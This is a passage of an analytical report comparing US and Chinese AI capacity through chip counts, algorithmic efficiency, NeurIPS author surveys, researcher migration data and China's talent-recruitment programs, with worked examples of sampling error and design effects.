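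The argument is weaker than it looks because the United States may also have an advantage in the small group of people who can train a frontier model. Freedom Frequency's Wang thinks the advantages in compute and talent are connected, since Chinese researchers move to America partly because they can use much more compute there. Parrack expects this connection to grow stronger, because a country with more chips can run more experiments and more AI systems that do research at once.

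### What Chinese developers say about chips

Advocates of compute as the better measure quote DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng most. He said that money had never been DeepSeek's problem, but "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". The Institute for Progress, an American think tank that wants tighter export controls, says he "put it best". But Liang was comparing chips with money, so his remark does not show that DeepSeek had all the researchers it wanted, and its hiring plans in 2026 suggest that it did not.

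Liang's earlier conduct is better evidence. In CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, he describes how High-Flyer, the hedge fund from which DeepSeek grew, went from one GPU to 100 in 2015 and 1,000 in 2019. He said the fund had always aimed to deploy as much computing power as possible so it could run larger experiments. It later spent roughly $180 million on two data centers. At that time only four other companies in China had as many chips, all of them major technology companies.

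A list of the largest Chinese chip owners would therefore have included a little-known hedge fund, High-Flyer, alongside the country's technology giants. The list would have had only five names, few enough to investigate one by one. But it would not have shown what High-Flyer meant to do with its chips. Liang said the fund was looking for a way to describe the entire financial market.

Kyle Chan testified to the House select committee on China in 2026 that limited capital and American export controls both restrict other Chinese companies' access to compute. He compared Alibaba's plan to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years with the roughly $80 billion Microsoft spent in 2025. A low chip count can therefore reflect a company's finances, which could improve without any change in export policy.

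Some of the strongest statements about compute come from interested parties. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, argues that democracies can secure a commanding lead by 2028 if governments tighten Chinese laboratories' access to advanced chips. Anthropic's interest is not a reason to dismiss its argument, but Liang's remark carries more weight because he was describing his own company's problem.

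### When the same chips do more

The main objection to compute data is that developers keep getting more capability from each operation. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of how fast this efficiency is rising. Epoch AI found that the compute needed to reach a set level of performance halves about every eight months, and the other two estimates are gains of threefold and about fourfold a year. With a threefold gain, an analyst who assumed last year's efficiency would underrate a rival's new model as badly as one who missed two-thirds of its chips.

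Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested where such gains come from. They trained small models on combinations of the public training recipes and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025, and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times as efficient and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient, for a combined gain of about 44-fold in six years, or slightly less than a doubling each year. This is slower than the other estimates, but Patel and Han's largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, about two million times fewer than in the GPT-4 calculation above, and they suspect that better data matters less for large models.

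OpenAI's records suggest that progress can also speed up abruptly. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

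No one could have predicted that change from global chip sales. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. But METR plotted loss against each model's release date rather than its training compute, so the seven-fold figure does not measure efficiency. OpenAI may have found better methods, used more chips, or both.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a mixture. On this account OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining. It then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and could quickly use computing capacity it already had. The pseudonymous writer does not claim that this is definitely true, only that other explanations should have to beat it. A METR staff member quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of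 Intelligence*, puts more weight on efficiency and calls it "one very large component" of the acceleration in AI research.

The break may also matter less than it appears. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artifact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. He also reports that OpenAI admits its test sample was small. Anthropic's Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the newer model was far more capable. Two broader indices of capability show no break like the one in the loss data, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

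Those who favor compute can reply that efficiency multiplies the value of chips rather than replacing them. If a new method triples what everyone gets from a chip, a country with seven times as many chips still has seven times the effective capacity. Patel and Han offer some support, since they think model research contributed mainly by making larger amounts of compute usable at all. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that a single good Chinese model proves little, because export controls affect a whole ecosystem more than any one training run.

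A rough calculation supports this reply. If training compute at the frontier grows fivefold a year and efficiency grows threefold, effective compute grows fifteenfold. A country with equally good methods but a seventh of the leader's compute would be about eight and a half months behind. With a fifth of the leader's compute it would be about seven months behind, and with a ninth, about ten. CAISI's tests put DeepSeek eight months behind, and Wang puts the American lead at six to nine months.

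The match could be luck, since the comparison assumes that each country's largest training run is proportional to its total compute. It also assumes that Chinese researchers get as much from a chip as American ones do, which is a judgment about talent. When a rival releases a model, an analyst can check that judgment by comparing the model's performance with the compute that went into it. When the rival keeps its models private, an analyst counting its chips would miss a jump in efficiency like the one OpenAI may have made in 2026.

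## What conference author counts measure

Among counts of researchers, the Global AI Talent Tracker is the closest equivalent to a national chip count. MacroPolo published editions covering the 2019 and 2022 NeurIPS conferences and closed in 2025. Carnegie China, part of the Carnegie Endowment, took over the method and in September 2026 published an edition covering the 2025 conference. Nearly every published claim about how many top AI researchers work in China or the United States comes from one of these editions or from someone who copied their method.

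### How the tracker classifies a researcher

The compilers sample authors from the papers accepted at one year's NeurIPS. They look up where each author earned a first degree, which they use as a proxy for country of origin, and where the author works now. Kaiming He, for example, went to Tsinghua University in Beijing and is now a tenured professor at MIT, according to 凤凰网's *华盛顿邮报：全球AI精英六成来自中国，最强论文也都出自中国* (2026), a Chinese summary of Damien Ma's Washington Post article. The tracker would count him as a researcher of Chinese origin who works in the United States.

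Researchers' first degrees don't always show where they are from. The AI researcher Fei-Fei Li grew up in Sichuan but earned her first degree at Princeton, so she would count as American. A trial version of the tracker, MacroPolo's *Chinese AI Talent in Six Charts* (2019), avoided some of these errors by using the location of an author's high school when it was known. The later editions use the first degree.

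Workplace is harder to define, because many companies have laboratories abroad. The trial version went by headquarters, so a Chinese researcher at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing counted as working for an American institution. The paper on ResNet, a way of building very deep neural networks, came from that laboratory. According to 凤凰网, the journal Nature found it to be the most cited research paper of this century. Its authors would be credited to the United States in a count by headquarters, but to China in a count by location.

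In the 2019 edition, MacroPolo classified researchers by their institution's headquarters when it described those at US institutions, and by physical location when it reported where researchers of Chinese origin had ended up. It also included graduate students, so "working in China" can mean studying for a doctorate there.

AI World, which counted the affiliations on NeurIPS 2025 papers, notes that many leading authors hold posts at both a university and a major AI laboratory, such as Google DeepMind. A count that lists them only under their universities understates how many work in industry.

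### The series from 2019 to 2025

The table gives the tracker's main results. The MacroPolo rows use figures from *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (MacroPolo, 2023) and *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025). Sheehan helped create the tracker. The last row comes from *China is winning the AI talent race* (The Economist, 2026), which applied MacroPolo's method to the 2025 conference six months before Carnegie published.

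| Conference and source | Authors sampled | Work in US | Work in China | First degree in US | First degree in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, MacroPolo | 675 | 59% | 11% | 20% | 29% |
| 2022, MacroPolo | – | 42% | 28% | – | 47% |
| 2022, Carnegie | – | 46% | 27% | – | 46% |
| 2025, Carnegie | 10,280 | 34% | 41% | 13% | 57% |
| 2025, The Economist | almost 4,000 | 32% | 37% | 12% | 51% |

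The two rows for 2022 describe the same conference, and both sets of workplace figures appear in Carnegie publications. Sheehan and Zhuang took theirs from MacroPolo's edition. Carnegie China gives 46.4 percent for the United States and 27.1 percent for China, according to The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*. Carnegie China probably reworked the older data, because the share with a Chinese first degree also changed, from 47 to 46 percent.

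The reason for the difference is uncertain, but Carnegie China can't have only dropped authors whose employer was unknown, because both countries' shares would then have risen in proportion, and China's fell. A switch from counting authors by location to counting them by their employer's headquarters fits better, since it would move DeepMind's staff in London and Microsoft's in Beijing into the American total. Leaving out graduate students could have a similar effect if they make up a larger share of China's authors than of America's.

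The choice of 2022 baseline affects the measured US decline more than the Chinese rise. Between 2022 and 2025, the US share fell by 12 points on Carnegie's figures, but by only 8 from MacroPolo's baseline of 42 percent. China's share rose by about 13 points with either baseline. It is safest to compare figures from the same compiler, using MacroPolo's 42 percent for the change from 2019 to 2022 and Carnegie's 46 percent for the change from 2022 to 2025.

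Anyone who looks for the tracker online may find an imitation at archivemacropolo.org. That address once held MacroPolo's real archive, with a notice that the think tank had ceased operations and would publish nothing new there. It now hosts a page called *The Global AI Talent Tracker*, labeled "Version 3.0", which lists the share of China-educated researchers who still work in China as 11 percent. Carnegie's figure is 69 percent. News sites have repeated the imitation's numbers as MacroPolo's.

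The imitation's numbers are not credible, and analysts should not use any of them. The page reports only 4,622 authors on about 9,000 papers from three conferences, but NeurIPS 2025 alone had more than five times as many authors on fewer papers. The page also puts the share of top researchers educated in China at 38 percent, while the site's front page, *Mapping AI's Global Landscape*, puts it at 47 percent.

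### Sampling error

With a random sample, the margin of error at 95 percent confidence depends on the share being estimated, p, and the number of people sampled, n:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

1. For 2019, p is 0.29 (the share with a Chinese first degree) and n is 675. The margin is 1.96 × √(0.29 × 0.71 / 675), or about 3.4 percentage points.
2. For 2025, p is 0.41 (the share working in China) and n is 10,280. The margin is 1.96 × √(0.41 × 0.59 / 10,280), or about 1 point.

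The formula assumes that the sample is a small part of the population. Carnegie's sample covers 40 percent of all authors, so if it were random, the true margin would be closer to 0.7 points. Random sampling error therefore cannot explain China's 6-point lead as a workplace in 2025, let alone its 30-point rise since 2019.

Sampling error could explain some of the changes in smaller countries. MacroPolo warned that its samples for some regions were very small, with fewer than 35 people for the whole Middle East. A share of 50 percent among 35 people has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. MacroPolo also found that Singapore lost 65 percent of its top-tier researchers between 2019 and 2022, yet by 2025 two of Singapore's universities were among Carnegie's top 20 institutions. Chance differences in who was sampled may account for part of that swing.

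The formula also treats every author as a separate random draw, which is wrong if the compilers draw papers and then include everyone on them. The Economist sampled this way, choosing 600 papers at random and tracing almost 4,000 authors, or between six and seven per paper. Coauthors often work in the same laboratory, so once an analyst knows where one works, the others add little information.

Statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by a "design effect" of 1 + (m − 1) × ρ. Here m is the number of sampled authors per paper, and ρ measures how alike coauthors are, from 0 if they are no more alike than strangers to 1 if they always work in the same country. If ρ is 0.5, The Economist's design effect is about 3.8, and its 4,000 authors are equivalent to about 1,040 independent ones. The margin of error on China's 37 percent then grows from 1.5 to 2.9 points, and the margin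 on its lead over America's 32 percent grows to about 5 points, as large as the lead itself. The Economist's count alone is therefore only weak evidence that China had overtaken the United States as a workplace.

MacroPolo's early figures may have the same problem. The Economist says it replicated MacroPolo's method, which suggests that MacroPolo also sampled whole papers. However, *Mapping AI's Talent Pipeline*, a newsletter article about the 2019 edition, describes a random choice of authors. If MacroPolo sampled papers with four authors each, and ρ was again 0.5, the margin of error for 2019 was about 5.4 points rather than 3.4. Clustering matters less for Carnegie's much larger sample. Even if it halved the sample's effective size, the margin would be only about 1.3 points.

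### Who is missing from the sample

Carnegie's sample isn't random, which is a different weakness. Stan (2026) explains in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* that the data come from OpenReview, the platform NeurIPS uses for submissions. Researchers enter their own career histories there, and the study covers only those whose histories run from first degree to current employer, leaving out the other 15,397 authors.

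A bigger sample would not correct this if people who fill in their profiles differ from those who don't. If 36 percent of the missing authors worked in China, instead of 41 percent, the true share for the whole conference would be about 38 percent. That 3-point error is three times the sampling margin. The true share could also be above 41 percent, since nobody knows whether researchers in China or in the United States are more likely to leave a profile incomplete.

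The switch to OpenReview also makes the trend less certain. Carnegie says it used the same methodology as the earlier editions and that the main difference is the larger sample, which AI tools made possible. But MacroPolo used a small random sample, and in the trial version its staff researched each person individually. Some of the change between 2022 and 2025 could therefore come from differences in who was included.

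The Economist's count is a check on Carnegie's because The Economist started from randomly chosen papers and looked people up with a mix of AI and manual searching. All four of its national shares for 2025 are 6 to 11 percent lower than Carnegie's. One would expect this if The Economist's total included people it could not trace and Carnegie's did not.

Comparing only the two countries removes this difference. In both counts, 54 percent of authors who work in either China or the United States work in China, and 81 percent of authors who took a first degree in either country took it in China. Incomplete OpenReview profiles therefore probably did not distort this comparison much, unless the same kinds of people were hard to trace by both methods.

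### Whether these authors build frontier models

The two counts are thus good evidence about who publishes at NeurIPS. Carnegie goes further and calls these authors the "Navy Seals" of the field, the people most likely to advance the technology. This is harder to accept now that the conference is so large. NeurIPS accepted 1,428 papers in 2019, 2,671 in 2022 by MacroPolo's count, and 5,823 in 2025. Its authors are probably a less select group than they were in 2019, unless the number of outstanding researchers has grown as fast.

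Growth also means that a country's share can fall while its research expands. Multiplying each country's share by the total number of papers gives a rough count of its output. America's share of NeurIPS fell from 59 percent in 2019 to 34 percent in 2025, but its output rose from about 840 papers to about 1,990. Chinese output rose about sixteenfold over the same period, from roughly 150 papers to 2,360.

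MacroPolo described the authors it counted as the top 20 percent of AI researchers, based on the conference's acceptance rate. In 2019, according to *Global AI talent flows* (2021), 15,920 researchers submitted 6,614 papers to NeurIPS, which accepted 21.6 percent of them. But this rate applies to papers, and one person can submit several. If each paper had the same independent chance, a researcher named on five submissions would have had a 70 percent chance of at least one acceptance. Members of large, productive groups can therefore enter the "top tier" without being among the best fifth of researchers.

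Researchers in the two countries also have different reasons to publish. The Economist notes that Chinese scientists often need papers at top conferences for university promotion, and that Chinese companies' practice of releasing their models openly may encourage their staff to publish too. In the United States, leading researchers increasingly work at secretive frontier laboratories.

A fairly small difference in publishing habits could account for China's lead. Carnegie's figures imply about 119 authors working in China for every 100 in the United States. If American researchers were just 16 percent less likely to publish at NeurIPS than researchers of the same quality in China, the two countries would actually have equal numbers of such researchers. And if American laboratories became more secretive between 2022 and 2025, some of the apparent decline in American talent came from their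 publishing less.

Peking University has replaced Google at the top of the ranking of institutions, and Tsinghua University and KAIST, a South Korean university, came second and third in 2025. This shows how far the conference has moved from the companies that build frontier models. Google may have lost researchers or let them publish less, or universities may have grown faster. The ranking is consistent with all three explanations, but only a loss of researchers would mean that Google had become weaker.

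### Narrower and broader groups

The share of authors who are Chinese-born has depended on how selective the group is. In the trial version for 2018, MacroPolo estimated that about a quarter of all NeurIPS authors were Chinese-born. But among the 113 authors whose papers the organizers chose for oral presentation, only ten were Chinese-born, and all ten worked at American institutions or were about to join them.

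By 2022 the difference was smaller but still large. NeurIPS (2022) reports that that year's conference had 184 main oral presentations from 9,634 full submissions, or about 2 percent, and MacroPolo published separate figures for a "top ~2%" of researchers. MIT Technology Review (2024) reports that 26 percent of researchers in 2022 were Chinese and 28 percent American. These figures must be for that elite group, because MacroPolo put China at 47 percent of all authors. MacroPolo also found that the United States was still "far and away" the leading place for the elite group to work.

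Which country leads can depend on which group of authors is counted. The White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025) said that the United States still produced a larger share of top AI researchers than other countries. That contradicts MacroPolo's figures for all NeurIPS authors in both 2019 and 2022 but agrees with those for the top 2 percent. The narrower group is probably the better guide to frontier programs, although papers are chosen for oral presentation because they are interesting, not because their authors can run a large training project. China's share of this group was also rising quickly, from 9 percent of oral presenters in 2018 to about a quarter of the top 2 percent in 2022. Carnegie's main findings for 2025 don't report this group separately, so they don't show whether China has since taken the lead in it.

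China's lead is much larger in broader counts. According to 凤凰网, the data firm Digital Science counts 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, a ratio of 3.6 to 1. But The Economist, using the same firm's data, reports that 47 percent of China's researchers are students, compared with about 30 percent in the West. If the Western figure holds for the United States, removing the students leaves about 27,000 people in China and 9,800 in the United States, or 2.8 to 1. Many of those students will become experienced researchers, so the full count is a better guide to the 2030s than to who can train a frontier model today.

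The Economist also projects that China could have twice as many top researchers as the United States by 2028. A straight line from MacroPolo's 2022 workplace shares through The Economist's 2025 shares does reach about 46 percent for China and 22 percent for the United States in 2028. But the projection is a forecast of who will publish at NeurIPS, and it assumes that the conference's growth and each country's publishing habits will continue.

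### Lists of the people who built a model

Some companies name the people who worked on a model. These lists avoid the main weakness of conference counts, because everyone on them helped build or release a particular system. The Economist examined 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5 and found that 15 percent had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. About 35 percent of NeurIPS authors at American institutions had earned their first degree in China.

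The GPT-5 list may not show that the conference overstates how much American frontier laboratories rely on researchers from China, because it also includes marketing, design and leadership staff. If only about 205 of the 483 people listed were researchers, and all 72 with Chinese degrees were among them, the share would be 35 percent, the same as at the conference. A leaked roster of Meta's new superintelligence laboratory in 2025 described half of its researchers as being from China, which suggests that the conference understates this reliance. But Meta had hand-picked this small team, and being from China is not the same as holding a Chinese degree.

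Analysts can also use contributor lists from Chinese laboratories to check career databases. The Economist found that none of the core contributors to DeepSeek's R1 model held a degree from outside China. Zegart and Johnston, using OpenAlex, had found that half of the DeepSeek Key Team members with known affiliations had spent part of their careers abroad. Both findings could be true, because the groups may differ and a visiting post abroad doesn't lead to a degree. But the simplest explanation for at least some of the gap is that OpenAlex wrongly attributed other people's career records to DeepSeek's researchers.

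Neither The Economist nor Carnegie reports how many people on these lists are also NeurIPS authors. That count would be the most direct test of whether NeurIPS authors include the people who build frontier models. Even if they do, those people's moves would barely change the national totals. If all 483 GPT-5 contributors had published at NeurIPS in 2025 and then left the United States, the American share of authors would have fallen by less than 2 percentage points.

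## Migration, retention and state programs to bring researchers home

To judge whether a program is gaining or losing people, an analyst needs to know how many move in a given period, but most published "flow" figures do not measure that.

The Carnegie Endowment reports that in 2025 the United States had a net gain of 2,145 researchers and China a net loss of 1,729. Comparing the share of sampled authors who work in each country, which The Information gives to one decimal place, with the share who took a first degree there produces nearly the same numbers. The figures therefore seem to cover moves made at any time since that degree, although the wording suggests moves during 2025.

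1. In the United States, 34.2 percent of the 10,280 sampled authors had jobs or were studying, or about 3,516 people. About 13 percent, or 1,336, had an American first degree. The difference is +2,180.
2. In China, the workplace share of 40.6 percent is about 4,174 people, and the 57 percent with a Chinese first degree are about 5,860. The difference is −1,686.

Rounding in the percentages is enough to explain the small mismatches. The net gain is therefore the number of authors who work in a country minus the number who took a first degree there. It covers every move since they were undergraduates, whether in 1994 or 2024. It also depends on sample size, so if Carnegie had sampled twice as many authors, America's gain would have roughly doubled without anyone moving. As a share of the sample, China's net loss was about 19 percent in 2022 and about 17 percent in 2025, a much smaller change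 than headlines about Chinese talent suggest.

Carnegie's ratio of 30 Chinese-origin researchers in the United States to every American-origin researcher in China is based on very few Americans. At most about 1,800 of the Chinese-origin authors in the sample worked outside China, so at 30 to 1 the sample included no more than about 60 Americans in China. The 2022 sample was much smaller. If it had 675 people, like the 2019 one, the earlier ratio of 46 to 1 was based on three Americans at most, and a fourth would have lowered it to about 33 to 1.

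### Following the same hundred people

A better way to measure movement is to follow the same people over time. Sheehan and Zhuang took the 100 researchers in the tracker's 2019 sample who had earned their first degree in China and worked at American institutions, and looked up where they worked in late 2025. Eighty-seven were still at American institutions, ten had moved to Chinese ones, and three had moved elsewhere.

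Because the sample had only 100 people, the 95 percent confidence interval for the 10 percent who left for China runs from about 6 to 17 percent, or between 1 and 3 percent a year over six years. The 87 who stayed in the United States did so through long visa delays, a series of indictments of Chinese researchers (many of which failed) and a pandemic that cut most flights between the two countries. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42 percent felt that the US government had racially profiled them.

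Official statistics show similar rates for science as a whole. *U.S. stay rates for S&E doctorates holding temporary U.S. visas* (2026), from the US government's center for science statistics (NCSES), covers foreign citizens who earned American doctorates in science and engineering. Of the Chinese citizens who graduated between 2017 and 2019, 83 percent were living in the United States in February 2023, as were 85 percent of those who graduated between 2012 and 2014. An earlier edition put the five-year rate at 88 percent and the ten-year rate at 81 percent. The drop in the five-year rate could be an early sign that more graduates are leaving, but these are survey estimates, and the ten-year rate rose.

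The return rate counts all ten people who went to China equally. One of them, Yang Zhilin, earned his first degree at Tsinghua University and his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon, and in 2023 founded Moonshot AI, the company behind the Kimi models. If the other nine had stayed in America, the return rate would have been 1 percent, and China would still have gained one of its leading AI companies.

Sheehan and Zhuang found that, of the ten researchers who returned, two founded companies, two took senior posts at large technology companies and five became professors at leading universities. Of the 87 who stayed, three founded companies. The returnees look more entrepreneurial, but with groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in twelve. A sample of 100 is also too small to measure how often someone like Yang returns. If one researcher in a hundred could found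 a frontier laboratory, a random sample of 100 would include none of them 37 percent of the time.

Press lists of famous returnees name exceptional people but give no total to compare them with. South China Morning Post's *10 scientists and experts who have left US and UK for China* (2026) presents ten people whose stories "resonated with our readers". They include a black hole researcher, a neurobiologist who studies the sense of smell and a Nobel laureate in chemistry, and only a few of the ten work in AI. Liu's *The returnees* (2026) describes a "talent reversal" in AI itself, with a growing number of researchers going back.

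The number of returnees can grow even if the rate of return stays the same. If Carnegie's share is right, about 8,800 authors at NeurIPS 2025 worked in the United States. If The Economist's share is also right, about 3,100 of them had a first degree from China. At the rate Sheehan and Zhuang found, about 50 of these 3,100 would move to China in an ordinary year. A newspaper could therefore name ten new returnees from that conference every few months, even if returning had become no more common.

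### Why more Chinese researchers now work in China

Although few leave America, the share of Chinese-origin NeurIPS authors who work in China rose from 57 percent in 2022 to 69 percent in 2025. Returns can account for only a small part of this 12-point rise. If the 43 percent who worked outside China in 2022 returned at the rate in Sheehan and Zhuang's sample, about 5 percent of them would have moved to China by 2025, raising the share by 2 points. Even at the top of the confidence interval, returns would have added only 4 points.

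Most of the rise must therefore come from people who had not published at NeurIPS before. They either never left China or came back before they first appeared in the data. Sheehan and Zhuang reach the same conclusion more cautiously. They say America keeps the researchers it has, but a larger share of talented Chinese researchers seem never to go there.

According to Carnegie, the likely reasons are that graduates can more easily find work in China's AI industry and that tighter visa rules make it harder for them to enter the United States. In The News International's *China overtakes US as top workplace for AI researchers* (2026), Carnegie's Damien Ma likewise describes a push and a pull, and credits the pull to companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot. Neither account separates the two effects. The rising share is evidence of a stronger industry if jobs are keeping researchers in China,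 but visa rules could have raised it even if the industry were weak.

China can keep a larger share of its researchers while the number working abroad, including in the United States, also grows. Chinese-origin authors outside China fell from about 20 to 18 percent of all NeurIPS authors between 2022 and 2025, but the number of papers more than doubled. If the number of authors grew in proportion, the number of Chinese-origin authors working abroad nearly doubled. Among the conference's US-based authors, the share with Chinese first degrees rose by 4 percentage points.

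### Recent graduates and late returns

Return rates also depend on how long people have had to return. China AI Atlas' *Talent Flow View* groups 10,969 Chinese-affiliated AI researchers by the year they finished their doctorates, with 164 people in the 2015 group and 1,480 in the 2025 group. Those who return tend to do so seven to ten years after graduating, and most of the people in the data graduated more recently than that.

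Rapid growth in a field makes its researchers look less likely to return than they are. Suppose that everyone in two groups of these sizes went abroad, and that 30 percent of each group will eventually return, always in the eighth year. By 2026, only the 2015 group has passed its eighth year, and 49 of its members have returned. Dividing 49 by all 1,644 people gives a return rate of 3 percent, a tenth of the true figure. If the groups had been equal in size, the same method would have given 15 percent.

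Sheehan and Zhuang avoided the effect of growth by following a fixed group of 100 people, but six years may be too short. Some of the group were still students in 2019, and six were still finishing doctorates or in temporary research posts in 2025. The rate could therefore rise without any change in behavior.

Recent graduates, by contrast, inflate Carnegie's 69 percent. Someone who has just finished a first degree in Beijing and started a doctorate there counts as retained, but may take a job in California four years later. China AI Atlas finds that 79 percent of researchers with a Chinese doctorate now work in China, which suggests that most stay, but many of them also graduated recently.

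*Specific Antecedents of Entrepreneurial Intention Among Newly Returned Chinese International Students* cites Chinese government statistics in which the number of students returning in a year, divided by the number leaving that year, rose from 47 percent in 2010 to 82 percent in 2019. This ratio is not the share of students who return, because most of those who came back in 2019 had left in earlier years. If departures had halved in 2019 and returns had stayed the same, the ratio would have been 165 percent.

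Annual counts of scientists returning to China exist for fields other than AI. Stanford SCCEI's *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* summarizes a 2026 working paper by Shihang Ru and colleagues, who tracked authors in leading chemistry, physics and life science journals. They counted a return whenever a scientist with a Chinese name changed from an overseas affiliation to one in China. Annual returns rose from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022, and more than half of the nearly 10,000 returnees came from the United States. The method can count two people with the same name as one returnee, as probably happened in OpenAlex's data on DeepSeek's staff. Part of the rise also reflects growth in the number of Chinese scientists publishing in these journals.

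Unlike Carnegie's figures, Ru and colleagues' series records the year of each move. It also shows that between 2003 and 2022, the more cited half of Chinese scientists in the United States became about 3 percentage points more likely to return, relative to the less cited half. Chemistry accounts for almost all of that change, so the same may not be true of AI.

### From Thousand Talents to Qiming

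For almost forty years, the Chinese government has paid researchers to come home. The National Academies' *International Talent Programs in the Changing Global Environment* (2024) traces the first incentives to 1987. The Chinese Academy of Sciences began its Hundred Talents Program in 1994, and the Thousand Talents Program, the best known, followed in 2008. A full-time recruit could receive 3.5 million yuan (about $490,000) to start a laboratory and at least 1 million yuan to settle in. *Returning Scientists and the Emergence of Chinese Science System* (2019) estimates that all the programs together had brought back at least 16,000 scientists and entrepreneurs by 2018.

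Many recruits had not moved to China. In a sample of 501 of the first 1,500 Thousand Talents recruits, 73.5 percent participated only part-time, and those on the short-term plan spent two or three months a year in China. If the sample was representative, about 400 of the 1,500 had returned permanently. A related competition for overseas entrepreneurs shortlisted 2,528 projects between 2006 and 2018, and 17 percent of them relocated to China.

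Thousand Talents' part-time appointments worried US officials more than full-time returns did, because a scientist who travels back and forth can pass on new work every year, not just what they knew when they moved home. Some participants also hid their Chinese posts from their American employers. According to CSET, the Chinese Communist Party issued a gag order about the program after it drew the attention of US investigators. In 2019 the Chinese government combined the program's branches into one with a different name.

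A Reuters investigation published in The Japan Times (2023) found that China had quietly revived its Thousand Talents recruitment drive two years after it stopped promoting it. The reporters reviewed more than 500 government documents and spoke to three people familiar with the program. Recruits typically received signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000) and help with buying a home. The successor program, Qiming, recruits in fields that include semiconductors. China's industry ministry supervises it, according to Asia Business Daily's *China Secretly Strives to Secure Overseas Semiconductor Talent Amid US Pressure*. Self-described recruiters advertised it openly on LinkedIn and the Chinese site Zhihu, according to South China Morning Post's *Tech war*.

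More recently China has tried to attract foreigners as well. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) describes a new visa for scientists and generous research grants, both introduced within the past two years. The results so far are poor, according to both this article and IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026). Carnegie's figures fit this account. They imply that only about 100 of the roughly 4,170 sampled authors who worked in China had a first degree from another country, compared with about two-thirds of those in the United States.

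### What the Young Thousand Talents program achieved

The most careful study of a return program is *Has China's Young Thousand Talents program been successful in recruiting and nurturing top-caliber scientists?* (2023), by Dongbo Shi, Weichen Liu and Yanbo Wang in *Science*. This branch of Thousand Talents recruited scientists under 40 and, unlike the main program, required them to work in China full-time (Axios, *China talent program increased young scientists' productivity, study says*, 2023).

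To learn whom China's Young Thousand Talents program attracted, Shi, Liu and Wang compared scientists who accepted an offer between 2011 and 2013 with 73 who refused one. Inside Higher Ed and Physics World's *Participants of China's Young Thousand Talents programme see productivity boost* both report that 339 accepted. The 399 in Stanford SCCEI's *Evaluating the Success of China's "Young Thousand Talents" STEM Recruitment Program* is probably a misprint.

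| At the time of the offer | Accepted | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Publications per year | 2.39 | 2.93 |
| Held a faculty post overseas | 14% | 89% |
| Annual research grants | $4,439 | $30,365 |

Those who accepted were good but not the best, ranking around the top 15 percent of early-career scientists in the United States with Chinese surnames. The table suggests that they differed from those who refused more in position than in ability, since the gap in publications is small and the gap in grants is nearly sevenfold. According to Inside Higher Ed, Wang told Times Higher Education that the offer was much less attractive to researchers who could already fund their own programs overseas.

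The team matched each returnee with a scientist who had stayed abroad. According to HKU (2023), Wang's university, the two had doctorates from the same institution, in the same field and from about the same time, with similar early publication and citation records. After returning, the returnees published 27 percent more papers than their counterparts and 144 percent more papers as last author, the position that in most sciences goes to the head of the laboratory.

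The returnees' ratio for last-authored papers was high largely because they had their own laboratories, while many of their counterparts still worked in somebody else's. Accounting for funding and team size reduced that ratio from 2.4 to 1.4 and left the returnees barely ahead in total publications. China therefore gained capable scientists who lacked resources and made them more productive by supplying those resources.

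The comparison matched people on their records but not on ambition, and those who expected to do well in China were probably more likely to go. Inside Higher Ed reports that all 339 had spent at least five years doing research in China, so anyone who gave up sooner is missing, which would make the program look more successful than it was. The gains were largest in chemistry and the life sciences, where researchers need expensive equipment and many assistants. AI researchers instead need chips, which a Chinese grant may not be able to buy.

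### Strength, shortage or intent

An analyst can learn little about a country's strength in AI from the mere existence of a return program. China had return programs in 1994, when it was far from the frontier in AI, and has them now that it is second to the United States. Such programs are therefore about as likely in a country that is weak in AI as in one that is strong, which statisticians express as a likelihood ratio close to 1.

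The terms a program offers are better evidence, mostly of a skills shortage. A government has little reason to pay half a million dollars per recruit for skills that are plentiful at home. Qiming's recruitment of semiconductor specialists is consistent with the chip shortage that Chinese AI developers complain about. DeepSeek's largely Chinese-trained staff suggest that China has less need to import people who can build models than people who can build chips, though China's foreign recruitment drive shows that the government still wants more of both.

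The fields a program favors are also evidence of intent. The 2019 program gave priority to strategic science projects and technologies in which foreign suppliers have a "stranglehold" on China. But its four areas of focus also included health care, the arts, and agriculture and rural development, so the program's existence alone is not enough to infer a push in AI. A sudden change in the fields or the pay would be more informative. Secrecy is weak evidence of a hidden military effort, because China stopped promoting Thousand Talents after American investigations made participation risky for its recruits.

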